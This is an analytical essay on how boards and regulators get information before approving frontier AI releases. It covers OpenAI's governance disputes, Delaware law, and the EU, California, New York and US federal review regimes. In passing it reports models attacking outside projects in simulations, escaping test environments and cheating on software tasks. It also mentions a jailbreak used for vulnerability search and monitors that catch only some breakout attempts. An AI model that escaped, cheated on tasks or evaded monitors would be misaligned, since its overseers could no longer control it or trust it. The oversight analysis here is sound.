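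The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is about what Altman told another executive. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that he falsely claimed OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports the testimony without naming the model. Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, identifies GPT-4 Turbo and adds that the company's top lawyer denied having said this. thezvi considers skipping the review defensible and objects only to the alleged lie about the legal advice. The distinction matters greatly to directors because a board can't weigh a request for an exemption that is presented to it as a settled legal question.

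The directors could also have done more themselves. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan, an outside tester of GPT-4, recalls speaking to a board member in late 2022, after testing the model for two months. She had seen a demonstration but had not used GPT-4, though she was confident she could get access. He blames the directors for not trying it and Altman for not making clear that it needed their attention. OpenAI removed him from the testing programme after learning of his conversations with outsiders. His account is first-hand but unsworn, and it covers only one director.

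Directors may also have been slow to share their worries with one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted.

### Altman's reply and the outside review

Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general denial doesn't resolve what he told directors about a particular feature or test. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", and said that he later supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also wanted Altman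 back, and testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process when it fired him.

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the published summary, quoted in Fortune (2024), the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited this conclusion in his response to Toner's interview and added that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman to be reinstated. Neither point addresses her specific claims.

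The summary and Toner's account can both be true. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because he misdescribed a safety review, without believing that any product is unsafe. In that case the firing would not have arisen from a product safety concern, but the directors would still have been unable to oversee safety. The summary attributes the firing to a "loss of trust" but does not explain what caused that loss.

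The evidence behind the review is also hard to check, because WilmerHale reported its findings to the board orally and OpenAI released no full report. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". If that person is right, some directors who now oversee Altman know the review's conclusion but not the reasons for it. A director who has only a one-line memo about a cyber test is in a similar position.

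### How OpenAI rebuilt the board's role

OpenAI strengthened the board's formal authority within a month of Altman's return. Its December 2023 guidelines let the board hold back a model even if management had judged it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). An internal advisory group would send its recommendations to both Altman and the board (Firstpost), so directors would not have to rely on Altman to pass them on.

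The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) followed in May 2024. It did not look very independent at first. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five OpenAI staff, so six of the nine worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). They could only make recommendations to the full board.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. This gave the committee a computer scientist who did not report to Altman. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman (Fortune, 2024). According to OpenAI's announcement, company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. It could also delay a release until OpenAI had addressed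 its concerns.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee part of their terms when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. The SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the for-profit OpenAI Group. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that the committee can halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter described the power more mildly, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may be reasonable for a single decision, but publishing the total number of delays would reveal no trade secrets, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether the veto has any effect.

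The OpenAI Foundation strengthened the committee's technical knowledge in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who led that work at OpenAI until 2021. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects CAISI from a conflict of interest, but it also means he shouldn't informally pass information between CAISI's testers and OpenAI's board.

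Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that Christiano joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation's announcement, which is probably more reliable, describes him as a non-voting observer at the company. That also fits Delaware's terms, which required at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to have no seat on the company's board within a year of the restructuring.

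### What the SSC can see

Under California's terms, Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions. This is an improvement on 2022, when directors could be unaware of a launch. But he is entitled only to what management has already prepared for the other directors, even if that is only a six-page memo.

Delaware law gives full directors a stronger right. Section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law lets a director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role, and the company has the burden of proving that the purpose is improper. Kolter and Christiano, the two SSC members with the most relevant technical training, seem to lack this right because they are observers, not directors, at the company that runs the tests. They could seek a test report indirectly, either by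 asking a colleague to use the right, since most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, or by relying on the Foundation's position as the company's controlling owner. Management would probably hand over a document long before anyone went to court.

No public rule seems to entitle the SSC to raw results, commissioned tests, a budget for its own staff, or papers a fixed number of days before a decision, though it may have some of these in private. When OpenAI agreed to the 2025 terms, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised the company, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

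OpenAI reported that the SSC had cleared GPT-6 Astra for release, but published neither the committee's reasons nor any conditions it set. The public record therefore does not show whether the committee reviewed the model thoroughly or relied on a briefing by management.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of deployment decisions. The October 2024 version required them to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors, before going ahead. They also had to share the underlying capability report and any internal and external feedback. This is a more specific promise than a briefing, since directors would see criticism from inside and outside the company alongside management's conclusion. But the board and the Trust would get these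 documents only after management had decided, and the policy did not require either body's consent to the release.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Risk Reports that assess Anthropic's models and safeguards together. Anthropic plans to publish them every three to six months. In some circumstances, the policy also provides for outside reviewers to see a report with few or no redactions, as METR did with earlier reports. Management appears to keep the final decision. Regular reports let directors examine the company's overall position when no launch is imminent. But a new model may arrive between reports, so directors need to ask which parts of the last report's argument still hold.

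Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal committees such as the AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. A model that has reached that level can be generally released only after a governance body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework does not give Alphabet's board a vote on individual releases. The people who approve a release are therefore probably better informed than most outside directors, but they work for the company that wants to launch.

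### What Delaware law asks of a director

Anthropic, Alphabet and both parts of OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines many of their directors' duties. It requires less of directors than an informed approval would, and a director can easily comply without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within the experts' competence. A director who reads "model did not cross the threshold" in a paper from the head of safety can normally accept it.

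The law protects directors who rely on reports, but only for "good faith, not blind, reliance", as the Delaware Supreme Court put it in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors in that case had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive, without seeing the agreement or any study of the price. The court held that the presentation was not a report they could rely on, because the chief executive was himself largely uninformed about its subject. A director given little documentation should ask who did the underlying work and what whoever wrote the board paper has read. Warning signs, such as a missing test or an outside result that contradicts the paper, make reliance harder to defend.

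However, directors seldom pay damages for carelessness alone. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to waive directors' personal liability for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. Section 141(e) is better understood as protecting honest directors than as giving anyone a reason to send them more evidence.

Directors have a separate duty to try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to the board. The court set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company's illegal payments for patient referrals. To hold them liable, shareholders have to show that the directors made no real effort to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Few claims succeed, because showing that the system worked badly is not enough.

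*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) closely resembles the problem of withheld evaluations. Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the manufacturer's managers had received positive listeria tests for years, but board minutes showed no sign that directors had heard about them. Management had given the board some favourable information about food safety but left out reports that were much less favourable. The board had no food safety committee, and no rule required managers to report to it on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, even though managers had regularly discussed operations with the board and the factories had followed various regulations.

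In the *Boeing* case (2021), the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, that directors had not discussed it regularly, and that managers reported on it when they chose to. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

Both rulings came before trial, when the court assumes that the allegations are true, so neither establishes what the directors did. It is also uncertain how far the duty covers the risks of an AI model. Delaware courts apply it most readily where a law regulates the danger, as with food and aircraft, and are reluctant to hold directors liable under it for ordinary business risks. But safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as it is to an ice cream maker. A director who has been given too few documents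 should ask what rule requires staff to send them to the board, as well as asking for the missing ones. The OpenAI board of 2022 had a review body for new models but seems to have had no reliable way of learning what that body had decided.

A third line of cases applies when an officer misleads the directors, which Delaware courts call fraud on the board. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), a chief executive negotiating a merger allegedly did not tell his board about a proposal that could have greatly increased his pay at the combined company. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim against him to proceed. It asked whether a reasonable director would have considered the hidden interest significant when evaluating the deal. That is close to the test for whether information is material to a release decision.

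These cases mostly concern mergers, where the officer's potential gain is easy to see. An executive who hides a bad test result before a launch may also benefit, for example through the value of his shares, but applying the doctrine to AI safety would be new. Officers also owe a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that this duty includes reporting serious warning signs within their area to those above them.

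For directors, these cases show the practical value of a written record. It is difficult to prove that someone misled a board by leaving a test out of a memo that wasn't presented as complete. It is much easier if a director asked in writing, "Has this model failed any cyber test since June?" and a named officer answered no. An attestation, a signed statement by an officer that the information supplied is complete and accurate, extends this protection to the whole file. The statement could still be false, but the officer will probably check more carefully before signing it.

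### Can closer monitoring make a board less informed?

Demanding more evidence may make a chief executive less forthcoming. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira point out that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also becomes better at overruling him. A chief executive who values control will therefore share less with a board that monitors closely. Shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board, which learns more from him because it interferes less.

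Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive values good advice at 10 points and a launch at 100. If he tells a friendly board about a troubling test result, the chance of losing the launch rises by 5 percentage points. That is an average loss of 5 points against a gain of 10 from the board's advice, so he shares the result. With a stricter board, the chance would rise by 30 percentage points and the average loss would be 30 points, so he withholds the result from the directors who would be more willing to act on it.

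This concern is broader than Aghion and Tirole's earlier point that a veto can discourage communication, because it applies to any increase in scrutiny. It also fits some of what happened at OpenAI, since an executive who expects directors to react badly has a reason to tell them late. But Toner described Altman as resisting oversight, and if he was, a friendlier board might have known less and objected less.

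The argument is strongest when the chief executive is the board's only source of information. Toner described something close to this, with the chief executive as the board's main link to the company. The friendly board in the example hears about the bad test only because he chooses to mention it. If directors would learn the result anyway, through a register or someone who doesn't report to him, he gains little by staying silent and loses some of their trust. The board can then monitor closely without losing the information that matters most.

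One independent source of information is the board's own staff. Even two or three people with technical training could read test reports full-time, which part-time directors can't do. They should work for the committee, which would set their pay and decide whether to renew their contracts. The main risk is that their summaries gradually become another layer between the directors and the evidence.

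A board can also use internal audit, the department that checks whether other departments follow their own procedures. The head of internal audit should report to the board, and the board should have to approve that person's appointment, budget and dismissal. Auditors can trace a figure in a board paper back to the test transcripts, or check a claim that a safety body approved three features against that body's records, which might have taken an afternoon at OpenAI in 2022. They can do this without judging whether a cyber test was well designed.

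Directors can also meet privately with evaluators, both outside assessors and the company's technical staff. According to a statement that TNW quotes, OpenAI's research leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to one head of safety. A committee that meets only the head of safety will hear one person's view of all three subjects. It could also meet each lead alone and ask what they would have added to the paper.

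American rules for listed companies already require most of this for financial accounts. The audit committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The New York Stock Exchange also requires companies to have an internal audit function, and requires the committee to meet separately with the internal and outside auditors. If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with their planned share offerings, their directors may have stronger rights to check revenue figures than safety claims.

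None of these sources removes the problem entirely. Engineers who know that auditors will read their notes may write fewer of them, and a chief executive who feels distrusted may stop sharing early doubts that appear in no record. The committee can help by making the same requests before every major release, so that a request doesn't signal suspicion. Adams and Ferreira also suggest that separating the board that advises from the board that monitors could help. OpenAI has two boards, but mostly the same people sit on both, so the separation probably helps little.

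### What to request before a vote

A board or committee could ask management for these items at least two weeks before it decides, with a shorter period only for an urgent safety fix:

1. **The register of tests.** It should come with a note from internal audit or an outside reviewer on whether it matches the logs.
2. **The full reports on the tests that matter most.** These should include the transcripts behind any result close to a threshold, and a technical adviser should be free to choose others.
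3. **The records of earlier approvals.** Directors should see what each internal review body decided, on what date, and for which features and version of the model. If management skipped a review on legal advice, the lawyer should confirm the advice directly.
4. **A list of everywhere the model is already in use.** This should cover internal deployment (use within the company), trials by partners and early access for customers, including use that nobody had authorised.
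5. **The case against release.** The file should contain dissenting views, the findings of any internal critics, and the options to delay or restrict the launch that management rejected.
6. **Time with the model.** Each director should use the version that will ship, and the committee's adviser should also test one without safeguards in a secure setting.
7. **Private meetings.** The committee should speak to the outside evaluators and the technical leads without management, and ask what they were unable to test.
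8. **An attestation with a list of exceptions.** A named officer should confirm that the file is complete, apart from specified items that management has withheld, and give the reason for each.

If management doesn't supply an item, the minutes should record the request, the answer, and why the committee went ahead or waited. A refusal need not block the release. For example, a committee might accept a summary of a biological weapons test if a cleared expert of its own choosing had read the full report. It should be much more reluctant to proceed without an approval record, which is quick to send and contains nothing dangerous.

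## What a regulator can compel

A regulator has only the powers that the law gives it, whereas a company's directors can ask for its records because they are responsible for running it. None of the main frontier AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. At most, a regulator can compel the developer to provide information. The table compares four regimes as they stood in December 2026.

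| Regime | Approval before release? | What the developer must submit | Can the authority demand more or test the model? | Maximum penalty for misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | A Model Report, normally by the time of release | Yes, both | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; incomplete answers count too |
| California, SB 53 | No | A public report at release; regular summaries of the risks of internal use | No special power to do either | $1 million per violation |
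| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | Public reports similar to California's | A state office can make further rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing; access to the model is voluntary | Only if the developer agrees | None in the order |

### Model Reports and binding questions in the EU

The European Commission's AI Office receives Model Reports under the Code of Practice. The code is voluntary and gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

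A signatory must give the office its Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could then have the model for about three weeks before the office receives the full justification for releasing it.

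The report has to explain why the developer decided to go ahead, describe its evaluations and include any reports by independent evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, it must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the most flattering samples, but five can easily miss an occasional failure. In UK AISI's first simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside projects in 12 per cent of runs. Five random transcripts from that test would contain no attack 53 per cent of the time. The office can ask for more samples, but the developer still decides which evaluations are relevant, because the code does not require a register of every test.

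The Commission can get much closer to a complete list by asking for one. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a developer's documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request must specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For a company with worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

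The word "incomplete" matters because a developer can mislead an approver by selecting which results to report, without saying anything false. But whether an answer is incomplete depends on the question. A developer asked to "describe your cyber evaluations" can still choose which results to include. It has much less room to do so if asked to "list every cyber evaluation you started on any checkpoint of this model since 1 June, including abandoned runs, and give each score", and it would risk a fine for omitting a run even if every figure it gave was accurate.

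If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's usual interface or other technical means, and can also ask for source code. It can use the same power to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The EU doesn't approve models before release, but once the Commission has evidence of such a risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

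The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Before then, it could only ask developers for access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

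The Commission first used Article 91 in late August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. That figure, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also reported, therefore mostly reflects copyright enforcement. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

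On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about models that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A duty to answer completely can't produce information that a company doesn't have, but it gives the company a reason to look for it, since even a negligent omission can lead to a fine.

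Staff numbers will limit how many answers the office can check. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It also reported that the Commission could interview a company's staff during an investigation.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. No official reviews this material before launch, and the law gives no agency special power to test the model or demand raw results, so the attorney general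 would have to rely on ordinary investigative powers.

Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping the text does little to help an official decide on a release, but it could help a later reviewer a great deal because it preserves a record of what the developer knew at the time.

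SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An omission is harder to punish under this rule than under the AI Act, because the attorney general would have to show that it made a statement misleading. In the invented cyber test, a developer that published the 9 per cent success rate and left out the 30 per cent might have broken the rule. A developer that accurately described one test and left out four others might not have, unless it presented that test as the whole record.

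New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was the closest any of these laws came to setting a standard for release. Amendments replaced the ban with disclosure duties close to California's and cut the maximum penalties. They also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules and might in time require a register of tests.

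Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of developers from 2028. An audit would improve on disclosure because someone other than the developer would look at the evidence. But its value will depend on whether the auditor can inspect test records or only check that the company followed its own published policy. A developer with a vague policy could easily pass the second kind of audit.

Two California bills deal with outside checks on AI models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies certify models under the attorney general's supervision and give certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to open their files, but the certifying bodies might compete for clients by asking for less. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting the public report auditor misconduct. Neither bill would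 require a state official to approve a release. Legislators amended both bills considerably, so anyone relying on them should check the current text.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these duties begin when a developer offers a model to customers, so they don't cover internal deployment. A capable internal model can write code, run experiments and attack other computers without being released.

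The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble suggests that purely internal use often doesn't count as placing a model on the market, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. So it is debatable how far the Act covers a powerful model that only the developer's staff use. A developer that signed the Code of Practice has promised to assess risks during development, but its Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market.

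California comes closest to compelling developers to share their safety assessments. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The office does not receive the full assessments, and it receives no summary from developers that have not assessed this risk.

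Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, so a regulator waiting for that model's launch report would never have received one.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

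The order's 30 days run before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". That release may come weeks before the public launch, so the model could change after the government has tested it. The order also provides for access to the model but doesn't mention the developer's own test results, so government reviewers could run their own tests without knowing what the developer's tests found.

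The review covers only cyber abilities, so a favourable result would provide little evidence about other risks, such as biological weapons or manipulation, unless the reviewers had also examined them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a broader shift in federal attention from AI safety to security.

The order contains no penalty for misleading answers, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, even in a voluntary process. Courts have generally punished silence only where the person had a legal duty to speak, and the order creates no such duty. A developer could therefore be prosecuted for lying about a failed test, but probably not for failing to mention it.

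Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) describes a briefing on the framework for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to that account, the framework excludes models that anyone can download, and officials encouraged companies to share other covered models as close as possible to their public release. Late sharing makes it more likely that the government tests the version customers will get, but leaves less time to act on the results. The White House had still not published the framework when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared on 10 September.

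Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, many of them at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. All five major American developers have agreed to give CAISI early access, and it had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so CAISI can sometimes see more of what a model can do than an ordinary outside tester can. But the agreements are voluntary, and Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

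### The restriction and return of Fable 5

The administration showed in June that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone.

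According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the decision reportedly followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Coleman adds that Mythos 5 became available again only to some American organisations.

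The public accounts describe one jailbreak and its repair. Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts "with high accuracy". But neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published the detection rate, the number of attacks they tried, or the standard the system had to meet. The detection rate is essential because even if a filter blocks 99 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

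The terms of the return are known mainly from press reports. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity to the government. The conditions are sensible, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is meeting them and don't know what would happen if it didn't.

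### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The government took a softer approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cyber abilities. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone*, citing The Information, reports that officials were "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI accepted the arrangement as temporary but objected to this kind of process as "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The model became public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

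Even less is known about what this review covered. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch article, published on the day of the public release, about the lack of transparency in both reviews. Meanwhile, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The government has published nothing to show whether its reviewers knew of this finding or thought it relevant.

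The standard was unclear to developers as well. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary written while both models were under restriction, argues that even the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do to satisfy it. Both reviews took place before the framework was finished, so this may have improved since. But without a standard, reviewers can hardly say in advance which result would lead them to refuse, and their approval is not well informed unless they can.

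### Whether "cleared" is the right word

Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "cleared" is accurate for that model in a narrow legal sense, because the government had imposed a restriction and then removed it. But officials may have concluded only that Anthropic had repaired one fault, not that the model was safe.

It is misleading to say that the government "approved" GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to delay the release at the government's request, and the delay ended without a published decision allowing the release. It would be more accurate to write that the government "did not object after a review whose results are unpublished". That wording is clumsy, but a customer who reads it won't assume that officials examined every serious risk.

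OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also went through a voluntary review before its release in September. Sam Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but that is the opinion of the company under review and doesn't reveal what the reviewers tested or concluded.

These cases also show how much authority a government can have without a formal power to approve releases. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as voluntary in form, but the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, including export controls. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its newest models for nearly three weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

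### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it fits on a single page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

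The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of the accord, in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and must make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

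The reporting line is the most useful part because directors would hear from auditors as well as from management, which OpenAI's board could not count on in 2022. The accord covers training, so it also applies to models that a company never releases. But the committee cannot vote on releases and has no stated right to see test results.

The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60 per cent of attempts to break out of a test environment. If it does, the auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended without asking whether 60 per cent is enough. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, to some extent, what the auditor measures.

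No formal mechanism enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The firm expects the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to compel documents and testimony from executives in its investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can use this power to check a company's public claims, including those about safety. But the investigation concerns past conduct, so it is unlikely to help anyone deciding on the next release.

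CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies agreed on at their 3 December meeting. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. An auditor that starts work at the end of December will have had about a month by then, so directors should probably treat its first report as a plan of work. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders may not be able to tell how well this goes.

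### The case for secret reviews, and its limits

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities officials worry about most, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Details of a working jailbreak are dangerous until every affected company has fixed it. Companies may also be more candid with reviewers if their answers won't reach competitors, journalists or people who might sue them.

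A secret test can also be better than a public one. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's public criteria. The main EU criterion is the amount of computing power used in training, which anyone can look up but only roughly measures a model's abilities. The NSA can base its threshold on what a model can do.

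If the government keeps its review framework secret, outsiders can't judge the review. A customer who learns that the government examined a model can't tell whether this took an afternoon or a month. Companies that officials didn't brief can't prepare for a standard they have never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, since officials had left smaller and open-source companies out of most of the discussions.

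Most of the reasons for secrecy concern the content of the tests, and an agency could publish a good deal without revealing it. A short public notice after each review could give:

- the dates of the review and the checkpoint that reviewers tested;
- the risks they examined, and any serious ones they did not;
- whether they tested the model without safeguards and saw the developer's own results;
- any conditions the developer accepted;
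- whether the reviewers finished their work.

None of this would help an attacker much. A company that had refused to share its results might object to the third item, but customers and other approvers would want to know about the refusal.

### Mandatory review and what happens when staff run short

Several members of Congress want to replace voluntary reviews with compulsory ones. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release or after a substantial change. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would examine chemical, biological and radiological threats as well as cyber attacks. These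 provisions would close the most important gaps in the executive order.

The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies the same weakness in a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, noting that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

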